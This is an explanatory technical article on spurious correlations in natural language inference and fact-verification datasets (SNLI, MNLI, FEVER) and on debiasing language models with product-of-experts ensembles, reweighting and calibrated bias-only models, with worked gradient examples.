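# Debiasing language models against spurious correlations with product-of-experts ensembles

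## What goes wrong when a language model learns a spurious correlation?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but not in general. Language models readily learn such correlations. For example, a model trained to spot contradictions between sentences may learn to treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, score well on test data collected the same way, and then fail on text where "not" has other uses. Debiasing methods try to prevent this. Some train the model together with a second model that learns the misleading cue, then discard the second model. Others try to erase the cue from the model's internal activations.

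### The two tasks

Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large dataset for the task, SNLI, by showing online workers the caption of a photo and asking for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, one definitely false. The instructions included an example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write:

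- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses for 570,152 pairs this way. Photo captions are a narrow kind of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) took its premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and government documents. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Its training data covers only five of the genres, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" test set from the other five. Workers received nearly the same instructions as before, which were to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

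The other task is fact verification. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators take a fact from a Wikipedia sentence, write it as a claim, and then alter the claim, for instance by negating it or swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information in Wikipedia to decide. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA is labelled "supported", based on one Wikipedia sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. The full task includes finding the evidence, but debiasing work usually supplies it along with the claim. The task is then equivalent to NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

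### What training rewards

A network such as BERT, pre-trained on large amounts of text, turns the sentence pair into a vector called the representation. A last layer uses that vector to compute a score u_k for each label k. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, by dividing e^(u_k) by the sum of e^(u_j) over all labels j. Training adjusts the whole network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is therefore close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

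The loss is the same however the model arrived at p. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims are in refuted claims, although refuted claims make up only about a fifth of the training set. Suppose a model looks only at this phrase, gives "refuted" a probability of 0.83 and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. Its average loss on claims containing the phrase is at most about 0.57, compared with 1.10 for an even guess over all three labels. The model has removed about half of the loss without using the evidence. Using the evidence would lower the loss further, but that is harder to learn, and there is now less to gain from it.

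### Words that give the label away

The simplest way to find such cues is to hide the premise. A hypothesis alone should be a poor predictor of the label, since one premise may entail it and another contradict it. Yet BERT fine-tuned on hypotheses alone reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), while always guessing the most common label gives 34.2% and 35.4%. Simpler classifiers do even better. fastText, which uses only the words and word pairs that occur, got 67.0% and 53.9% in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), and an older recurrent network got 69.0% and about 55% in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). It is unclear why BERT did worse than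 fastText, though tuning is presumably the reason, so each figure is best treated as a lower bound on how well the hypotheses predict the label. The test is still in use, but *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gives both 57.7% and 45.8% for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, so neither figure is very reliable.

The cues come from how people write when they have to produce thousands of sentences on request. Gururangan and colleagues identified which words go with which label and inferred the workers' strategies from them. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced something specific with something general, such as a dog with an animal or a guitar with an instrument. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose. For a contradiction, they negated the premise or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts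 nearly any activity. Cats appear often in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the workers' instructions, whose example includes the generic "animals", the word "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick.

Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets, and their results mostly fit this account. The largest gain over majority guessing, about 35 points, was on SNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. There was no gain on several datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs. But the gain was 21 points on one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older linguistic annotations, so hypotheses alone can help predict the labels even when crowd workers didn't write them.

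While building FEVER, Thorne and colleagues noticed in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim other than by adding "not", so they changed the interface to highlight any altered claim containing the word. Even so, when Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without evidence, it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. BERT might have learned from other text that some of the claims are false. To check this, they trained a smaller network twice, once with word vectors that carry knowledge from other text and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random vectors, so most of the advantage over guessing must come from the wording. Models can still benefit from the evidence, since in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scores 61.5% on FEVER from the claim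 alone and 88.9% when it also gets the evidence.

### Word overlap

The other well-known bias involves both the premise and the hypothesis. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can therefore learn to predict entailment when the two share many words.

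McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, split this into three nested rules of thumb and counted the MNLI training examples for and against each. (The counts are nested as well: each row includes the rows below it.)

| Rule: the premise entails... | A pair on which it fails | Examples in favour | Examples against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
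| any unbroken stretch of itself | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first, so the counterexamples do less to discourage the first shortcut than their number suggests.

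### Tests on which the shortcut fails

Ordinary test sets cannot reveal these failures, since they come from the same workers as the training data and contain the same cues. Accuracy on such data is called in-distribution accuracy. To detect the failures, researchers need bias-conflicting examples, where the biased feature points to the wrong label, rather than bias-aligned ones, where it points to the right label. A test set built to expose reliance on a known feature in this way is called a challenge set. Three kinds recur in the debiasing literature, and they differ considerably in reliability.

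McCoy and colleagues generated their test set, HANS, from templates. For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 examples. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not use implausible sentences, such as one where a book reads a student, as a clue. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were hard to tell apart in these sentences. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer.

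McCoy and colleagues mostly blame BERT's failure here on MNLI, which does too little to train a model to use the grammatical information it already has. BERT probably has enough of that information. In earlier work they cite, the same pre-trained network did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires at least telling subject from object.

The hard sets are simpler. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier over the SNLI and MNLI test sets and kept the examples it got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. For matched MNLI, the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, later made hard sets from MNLI's development data, whose labels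 are public. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can create new cues. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. A hard set is therefore better described as data in which the old cue is reversed or weakened, rather than as data without cues.

FEVER-Symmetric is built to remove the correlation between a claim's wording and its label. Schuster and colleagues started with pairs of claims and evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a Wikipedia sentence confirming it. For each pair, they wrote a second with the same label but a contrary fact, in this case that Roth is an American actor, with evidence to match. Swapping the evidence between the two claims yields two more pairs, both refuted. Every claim then occurs once as supported and once as refuted, so any phrase in it is equally likely to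 appear with either label. They did this for 239 original pairs, which gives 956 in total. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on this set. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because many of the new pairs state falsehoods, and a model that learned Roth's real nationality in pre-training could get them wrong for that reason too. The set also exists in two versions, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports on both, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

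### A definition

He and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the test data, with p and q for the probabilities under each. Suppose the input x consists of two parts: b(x), the biased features, such as the choice of particular words, and g(x), what really bears on the label, here the meaning of the two sentences. Suppose also that once the label y is known, b(x) and g(x) have no further bearing on each other. Then

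p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

Dataset bias occurs when the middle factor changes between training and test, so that p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)), while p(g(x) | y) stays the same. The biased feature may be just as common in the test data, but its relationship to the label is different.

Even a model that fits the training distribution P perfectly can make errors when a spurious correlation is absent from the test data. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction on the training data is proportional to p(y | b(x)) times p(g(x) | y). Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of training pairs containing "not" are labeled contradiction and 10% have each of the other labels. Take a pair containing "not" whose meaning is three times as likely under entailment as under either alternative. The ideal model for the training data gives contradiction 67% and entailment 25%, so it predicts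 contradiction. If "not" predicts nothing in the test data, entailment is the better prediction, with a probability of 60%.

The damage depends on how strongly the cue predicts the label. He et al. tested this by adding a label's name before each hypothesis in SNLI. In training, the added label was the true one with a fixed probability and otherwise random; in testing, it was always random. Models with ordinary training coped when that probability was low, but their accuracy dropped markedly once it passed 60%, and by about 20% when it reached 90%. At 100%, nothing in the training data distinguishes reading the label from understanding the sentences, so no training method can learn the difference from that data alone, and someone has to know or guess what the spurious cue, b(x), is.

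The definition also rules out the obvious remedy of deleting the biased feature. As He and colleagues write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label". The word "not" changes what a sentence means, so a system without access to it would be useless for NLI. The word therefore belongs to both g(x) and b(x), which means that the clean split and the independence assumption are idealisations.

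### Two different aims

"Removing the bias" can mean stopping a model's predictions from relying on the spurious correlation, or removing the biased feature from the model's representation of the input. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write a model as f(x) = F(R(x)), where R produces the representation and F, the last layer, computes the prediction from it. The first aim concerns the output of F, and the second concerns R(x). To check the second, researchers freeze the representation and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from it (for example, whether the hypothesis contains a negative word).

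Removing the feature from R(x), the second aim, also achieves the first, because F cannot use a feature that R(x) does not contain. Achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second, since F may simply give no weight to a feature that is still in R(x). For NLI the first aim looks like the right one, because the task needs "not". Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make this argument against removing hypothesis cues from the representation, because the full model needs some of the information that a hypothesis-only model uses. The second aim also has an advantage, since a new last layer could use any feature left in the representation. HANS, the hard sets and FEVER-Symmetric all score predictions, so a model could do well on all of them even if the biased feature were still easy to read from its representation.

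## How does a product of experts steer training away from a bias?

Product-of-experts debiasing tries to change what a model's predictions rely on, without directly constraining the model's representation. During training, a bias-only model predicts the answer from the biased features, so the main model only has to learn what that prediction leaves out.

### From modelling data to debiasing

Before this combination rule was used for debiasing, Hinton (2002) used it in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* to model complicated data, such as images of handwritten digits, with several simple probability models, which he called experts. Such models are commonly combined in a mixture, which averages their probabilities and so can't be more sharply peaked than its members. Hinton instead multiplied the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then divided by the total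 over all outcomes so that the results sum to one. Each expert can then rule out some outcomes by giving them very low probability, without having to be precise about the rest. For sentences, one expert could enforce agreement between tenses and another between subject and verb, and the product would favour sentences that satisfy both.

The division was the hard part for Hinton because the total has a term for every possible image or sentence. He developed a training method, contrastive divergence, that avoids computing it. A classifier with three labels doesn't need this method because its total has only three terms.

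In 2019, three groups independently used the product for debiasing: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; He and colleagues; and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. One expert learns the cue and is discarded after training, while the other is the model people use. This division of roles reverses some of Hinton's advice. In his simulations, experts that specialised separately beforehand were more likely to get stuck in poor solutions, so he started them all at random and trained them together. In debiasing, the specialisation is deliberate, because if one expert already accounts for the cue, the other can do little to reduce the training loss by learning it too.

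### The procedure

Clark and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the bias-only model on the training set with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, using only the biased features as input.
2. Freeze it. For each training example, compute its probabilities b_k for each label k, and the main model's probabilities p_k from the full input.
3. Combine them as c = softmax(log p + log b), which is the same as c_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j.
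4. Compute the loss on the combination, −log c_y, where y is the correct label, and update only the main model.
5. After training, discard the bias-only model and predict with p alone.

Any kind of predictor can serve as the bias-only model, as long as it is simple. For word overlap in NLI, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For a question-answering dataset, they used a tagger that marks the names of people and places. Simplicity matters because both models learn from the same examples. If the bias-only model memorised the training labels, c would be nearly perfect from the start and the main model would have almost nothing to learn. Clark and colleagues mention this risk but consider most bias-only models too simple for it to matter.

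### Residual fitting is the same objective

He and colleagues call their method DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". In residual fitting, a second model learns to correct a first model's errors, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. He and colleagues train a biased classifier, hold its scores s_k fixed, and then train the main model's scores u_k so that s_k + u_k gives the right label. The softmax of this sum is proportional to e^(s_k) times e^(u_k). The first factor is proportional to b_k and the second to p_k, so the result is again c_k. The two methods therefore minimise the same loss, although *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) counts them as two of its four ensembling strategies.

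He and colleagues also split the loss into parts, which makes it easier to see what the product adds:

−log c_y = −log p_y − log b_y + log Σ_k p_k b_k.

The term −log p_y is the ordinary loss, and −log b_y is constant because the bias-only model is frozen, so only the term with the sum changes training. The sum is large when p and b put their probability on the same labels, so this term penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model on every example, including those where the bias-only model is right. On those examples the ordinary loss favours agreement, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two terms.

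### The gradient

To see that balance, write the combination in terms of the main model's scores. Since p_k is proportional to e^(u_k), the loss is

−log c_y = −u_y − log b_y + log Σ_j b_j e^(u_j).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u_k is c_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Training moves each score against the derivative, so it changes u_k in proportion to t_k − c_k, the target minus the ensemble's probability. In ordinary training the change is proportional to t_k − p_k, so the product's only effect on the gradient is to replace p with c.

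Suppose a pair has "not" in the hypothesis, and the bias-only model assigns probabilities b = (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) to entailment, neutral and contradiction. If the main model currently assigns p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the products are 0.01, 0.045 and 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.455, gives c of about (0.02, 0.10, 0.88).

If the correct label is contradiction, the upward push on its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 in ordinary training. With the product, the push is only 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, because the ensemble already gives contradiction a probability of 0.88. If the correct label is entailment, the product increases the push on its score from 0.80 to 0.98. The loss increases even more, from 1.61 to 3.82.

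Both He and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues work out two extreme cases. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, so does the ensemble. The push disappears, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, b cancels out of the combination, c equals p, and the example has its ordinary effect. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the first extreme as the case in which the bias-only model classifies the example correctly, but the model must also be close to certain. In the example above, a bias-only probability of 0.80 still left about a quarter of the ordinary push.

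Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, add the case in which the bias-only model is certain and wrong. With two labels, each model needs only one score, m for the main model and w for the bias-only model, with positive values favouring the correct label. The push on m is then 1 − σ(m + w), where σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose m = 5, so the main model is already 99.3% sure of the correct answer. In ordinary training the push would be only 0.007, but if w = −5, it is 0.5. The main model has to become confident enough to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake, so bias-conflicting examples keep influencing training long after the main model gets them right. This only helps if the training data contains such examples. Sanh and colleagues found many in MNLI, using a small network as the bias-only model.

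A confident bias-only model can make an example count for more, which short descriptions of the method usually leave out. *UNMASK* (2026) describes product-of-experts methods as down-weighting the examples that the bias-only model predicts confidently, and Mathew similarly describes down-weighting based on that model's confidence. The exact condition follows from the formula for c, which gives c_y / p_y = b_y / Σ_k p_k b_k. The push on the correct label shrinks if b_y is larger than the average of b weighted by the main model's probabilities, and grows if b_y is smaller. In the example that average is 0.455, so the push shrinks if the correct label is contradiction (b_y = 0.80) and grows if it is entailment (0.05) or neutral (0.15). The effect also changes during training, because the condition depends on p.

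The method slows training. He et al. found that their debiased models converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four, and their smaller models for 80 instead of 30. A plausible reason is that gradients are smaller on most of the data. Mathew also says the separate bias-only model adds computation, though a frozen one has to run only once per example if its outputs are stored.

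### Why the cue stops paying off

The main model can still use "not" when it is trained with the product. On a contradiction pair that contains the word, training still raises the contradiction score, but by less than it would without the product. The product changes the total effect on that score over all pairs that contain "not".

With the proportions used earlier, 100 such pairs include 80 contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral pairs. If the main model has learned nothing yet, and gives each label a probability of one third, then in ordinary training each contradiction pushes the contradiction score up by 0.67 and each of the other 20 pairs pushes it down by 0.33. The net push is about +47, so the model learns to associate "not" with contradiction. When a bias-only model that gives contradiction 0.8 and each of the other labels 0.1 is added, each contradiction pushes the score up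 by only 0.2, while each of the other pairs pushes it down by 0.8. The upward and downward pushes each total 16, so they cancel, and the main model gains nothing by learning the cue.

Training brings the ensemble close to the best prediction for the training data, so the main model should end up with that prediction divided by b and rescaled. In the earlier example of a pair containing "not" whose meaning favours entailment, the best prediction on the training data was 67% contradiction, 25% entailment and 8% neutral. Dividing these by b (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) and rescaling gives 20%, 60% and 20%, which is the right prediction for test data in which "not" is uncorrelated with the label.

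Clark and colleagues justify the product in much the same way. Ideally they would train a model on input without the bias, but they usually can't construct such input, just as nobody can delete "not" from an NLI pair without changing its meaning. Instead, they supply the part of the prediction that comes from the bias and fit the product to the data, so the main model learns the rest. The derivation relies on the independence assumption from the earlier definition of dataset bias. It also divides by p(y), the frequency of each label, but they drop this step because MNLI's labels are balanced or because they want to remove the effect of label frequency anyway. In FEVER, whose labels are unbalanced, dropping the division means that the main model should learn to treat all three labels as equally common, because the bias-only model already accounts for their frequencies.

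In practice the cancellation is incomplete. Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of MNLI hypotheses that indicated the correct label 80% of the time, and gave the bias-only model only that token as input. After ordinary training, accuracy was 17 points higher on test data where the token was still informative than on data where it was random. After training with the product of experts, the difference was 5 points. It is unclear why any difference remained, since the bias-only model's input was exactly the misleading feature.

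### Weighting examples instead

A simpler method is to keep the ordinary loss but give some examples less weight. Clark and colleagues use this as a baseline, which they call reweighting. They multiply the loss on each example by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the probability the bias-only model gives to the correct label, so examples with a high b_y contribute little to the total loss.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose a more general version, debiased focal loss. The original focal loss reduces the weight of examples that a classifier already gets right, using the classifier's own probability. The debiased version uses the bias-only model's probability instead:

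−(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y.

Mendelson and Belinkov give the loss in this form; the original formula omits the minus sign. With γ = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and with γ = 1 it is Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Larger values reduce the weight of biased examples further. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default.

The table gives the push on each score in the worked example, with b = (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) and p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

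| Correct label | Method | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ordinary training | −0.200 | −0.300 | +0.500 |
| Contradiction | Product of experts | −0.022 | −0.099 | +0.121 |
| Contradiction | Reweighting | −0.040 | −0.060 | +0.100 |
| Contradiction | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −0.008 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Entailment | Ordinary training | +0.800 | −0.300 | −0.500 |
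| Entailment | Product of experts | +0.978 | −0.099 | −0.879 |
| Entailment | Reweighting | +0.760 | −0.285 | −0.475 |
| Entailment | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | +0.722 | −0.271 | −0.451 |

Reweighting and the product have a similar effect when the correct label is contradiction, but they differ when it is entailment. A weight multiplies all three pushes by the same number, so it can't change how the downward push is split between the wrong labels. In ordinary training, 63% of it falls on contradiction and 37% on neutral, and the two weighting methods keep that split. The product puts 90% of it on contradiction, the label the cue wrongly favours. The weights are also never larger than 1, so they can't strengthen the push from a bias-conflicting example as the product does.

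The weights also don't balance the data exactly. In the 100 pairs with "not", reweighting gives the 80 contradictions a total weight of 80 × 0.2 = 16 and each of the other labels 10 × 0.9 = 9. A model that used only the word "not" would then give contradiction a probability of about 47%, so some of the bias would remain. With γ = 2, the totals are 3.2 and 8.1, and the probability would be about 16%, which is a bias against contradiction. A γ of about 1.4 would balance these pairs, but if the cue were right 60% of the time instead of 80%, it would take about 1.6. No single γ can balance a dataset whose cues differ in strength, whereas the product adjusts to each b automatically.

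Clark and colleagues built a case where reweighting has almost no effect. They again added a token that names a label, but this time that label was correct only 3% of the time. The token therefore nearly rules out one label but doesn't help choose between the other two. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so nearly every weight is about 0.5. Halving the loss on all the data doesn't change which predictions minimize it, so the main model still learns to avoid whichever label the token names. With the product, the bias-only model already brings the ensemble's probability for that label down to about 3%, so the main model gets almost no training signal to lower it further.

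The results fit this explanation. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product. A model trained only with random tokens reached 78.9%, which is roughly the upper limit. In the earlier experiment, where the token usually named the correct label, reweighting was less than a point behind the product. So the extra information in a product matters most when a cue helps to exclude labels. These cues were artificial and tested in one dataset, so the results don't show which method works better on the biases that crowd workers introduce.

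### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attach the bias-only model to the main model as an extra branch and train the two together, rather than freezing the bias-only model in advance. They call this end-to-end training. The bias-only model learns from ordinary cross-entropy on its own predictions, and the main model learns from the loss on the two models' combined predictions.

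The main model and the bias-only model may share parameters, for example an encoder that turns sentences into vectors. The bias-only loss must not change these shared parameters, because it would train the encoder to make the hypothesis cues easier to use, and the main model would then rely on an encoder tuned to the bias it is supposed to avoid. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore stop the gradient of the bias-only loss before it reaches any shared parameters, so the loss trains only the parameters specific to the bias-only model.

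Training the bias-only model and the main model together is more convenient than the two-stage method because it takes one training run instead of two. The methods differ most at the start of training. An untrained bias-only model gives nearly uniform probabilities, so the main model's training is almost ordinary at first, and it may learn the cue before the bias-only model does. Once the bias-only model has learned the cue, the gradient pushes against the main model's reliance on it.

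### Several biases

Removing one bias may leave another untouched. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased a model against hypothesis cues only, it did no better than an ordinary model on HANS, which tests for word overlap. To cover both, they train a separate bias-only model for each bias and multiply all the predictions together:

c = softmax(log p + log b⁽¹⁾ + log b⁽²⁾ + …).

The joint method avoids training a single classifier on all the biased features, because that classifier could learn relations between the features. The method improved results on both HANS and the hard examples from MNLI.

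Multiplying treats each bias-only model as separate evidence. Suppose two of them both give b = (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) in the worked example, and the correct label is contradiction. Their product is equivalent to one bias-only model that is 96% sure, and the push on contradiction drops from 0.12 to 0.02. That is appropriate if the pair contains two separate cues, but if both models are responding to the same "not", the product counts it twice and corrects too much. The joint version of debiased focal loss avoids this by averaging the bias-only models' outputs, so two identical models have the same effect as one. However, averaging also prevents two separate cues from reinforcing each other.

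Other work combines the biases differently. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) passes the outputs of several bias experts through one softmax to get a single b, which is then used in the usual product. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) tries several ways of handling three known NLI biases together, based on Clark and colleagues' reweighting and product methods. It calls the approach a "mixture of experts", but its ensemble formula multiplies the probabilities, so in Hinton's terms it is a product of experts.

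The strength of the correction is also adjustable. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested SNLI-trained models on other NLI datasets, which contain SNLI's biases to different degrees. For these tests, they added a parameter α that controls how much the bias-only model influences the ensemble. They chose α separately for each dataset using labelled examples from that dataset, which the basic method doesn't need.

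## When does the product fail, and can a learned weight repair it?

The case for the product of experts depends on an independence assumption that real data often violate. It also requires the bias-only model's probabilities to be accurate, and they often aren't. Clark and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by training the main model to set the bias-only model's weight for each example.

### The derivation

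Write x_B for the biased features of an input, x_R for the rest of it and y for the label. Clark and colleagues start from the best possible prediction given the whole input, p(y | x_B, x_R), and rewrite it in three steps:

1. Bayes' rule, with x_R held fixed, gives p(y | x_B, x_R) ∝ p(y | x_R) · p(x_B | y, x_R). The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The missing factor is the same for every label, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one restores it.
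2. If x_B and x_R are independent once the label is known, x_R says nothing more about x_B, so p(x_B | y, x_R) = p(x_B | y).
3. Bayes' rule turns p(x_B | y) into p(y | x_B) · p(x_B) / p(y). Again p(x_B) is the same for every label and drops out.

The result is

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_R) · p(y | x_B) / p(y).

The bias-only model gives p(y | x_B). If the ensemble fits p(y | x), the main model has to give p(y | x_R), the prediction without the biased features.

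### Labels that are not equally common

Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(y), so the main model's target is p(y | x_R) / p(y), rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one of two labels makes up 10% of the data, and the meaning of an input is three times as likely under that label as under the other. The rare label then has a probability of 25% (0.1 × 3 against 0.9 × 1). Dividing by the label frequencies raises this to 75%, so the main model picks the rare label. On data with the same label frequencies, it will be wrong about such inputs three times out of four.

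*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shows that choosing the label with the highest p(y | x) / p(y) is still best for the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. The paper's method adds log p(y) to the classifier's scores during training and leaves it out at test time. This amounts to a product of experts whose bias-only model predicts from the label frequencies alone.

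Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, extend the idea to spurious correlations by adding the log of the joint frequency of the label and the biased feature. For a given value of the biased feature, this joint frequency is proportional to p(y | x_B), so their loss is again the product, without the division by p(y). They prove that minimising it maximises group-balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over all combinations of label and biased feature, as long as each input has only one value of that feature. The proof doesn't use the independence assumption. Leaving out p(y) is therefore reasonable if every combination matters equally, but lowers accuracy if the test labels are as unbalanced as the training labels and every example counts equally.

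A later method, from *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020), keeps the label frequencies by including p(y) as a separate factor, both in the ensemble and in the main model's predictions at test time. If the two models each learned the frequencies, the ensemble would count them twice.

### What the main model is driven towards

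The training loss sets a target for the main model whether or not the independence assumption holds. That target, as explained earlier, is the best prediction for the training data divided by the bias-only model's probabilities and rescaled:

p_y ∝ p(y | x) / b_y.

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* notes that weighting each example's loss by 1/b_y leads to the same optimum. Independence only affects whether this optimum equals the desired prediction, p(y | x_R).

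To see the role of b, suppose the input contains no evidence except the cue. There are two equally common labels, and the cue names the correct one 80% of the time, so p(y | x) is 0.8 for the named label and 0.2 for the other. If the bias-only model also gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the division gives 1 and 1, and the main model ends up at 50/50, as it should. If the bias-only model gives the named label 95%, the division gives 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 and 0.2/0.05 = 4. After rescaling, the main model gives the named label 17% and the other label 83%, so it has learned to favor the label the cue doesn't name. If the bias-only model gives the named label only 65%, the main model gives it 68%, and some of the bias remains.

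This overcompensation can override real evidence. The overconfident model gives the named label odds of 19 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 1, so the main model's odds for that label are too low by a factor of 4.75. Even if the meaning of the sentences favours the named label by 4 to 1, the main model picks the other label.

The division also removes useful cues along with spurious ones. If a word points to the right label 80% of the time in both the training and test data, an accurate bias-only model still leaves the main model at 50/50 for that word, so the main model loses useful information. He et al. acknowledge that their bias-only models may have access to such information. One of these models takes as input the words in the two sentences but not their order, and the words alone narrow down what the sentences can mean.

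### Calibrating the bias-only model

The bias-only models that assign 65%, 80% and 95% in this example always predict the same label, so they are equally accurate. They differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model assigns a label 80% on many examples, the label is correct on about 80% of them.

The bias-only model's calibration error is the gap between the probability it gives a label and that label's actual frequency among all examples given the same probability. For two equally common labels, *Uncertainty Calibration* proves that once this error passes a threshold, any further increase makes the main model agree less often with the prediction based on the unbiased features alone. The threshold is lower when those features leave more doubt about the label. For instance, the factor of 4.75 in the worked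 example changes no predictions if the meaning always favours one label by at least 20 to 1, but it changes many if the evidence is often weaker than 4.75 to 1. NLI has many examples with weak evidence because people often disagree about the right label.

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* also measures calibration error in bias-only models that other researchers had used. The error ranged from 3.01 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI to 9.83 for a word-overlap model on the same data. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, while the word-overlap model and a BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples were overconfident.

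The proposed remedy, MoCaD, adds a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main model. It comes in two versions. Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's scores by one learned number, which changes its confidence but never its choice of label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log-probabilities, which can also change the label. It reduced the two errors above to 4.47 and 0.87. The table shows the accuracy of BERT main models, averaged over five runs.

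| Test set and bias-only model | Ordinary training | Product | Product, temperature scaling | Product, Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1; claim only | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2; claim only | 63.9 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 69.1 |
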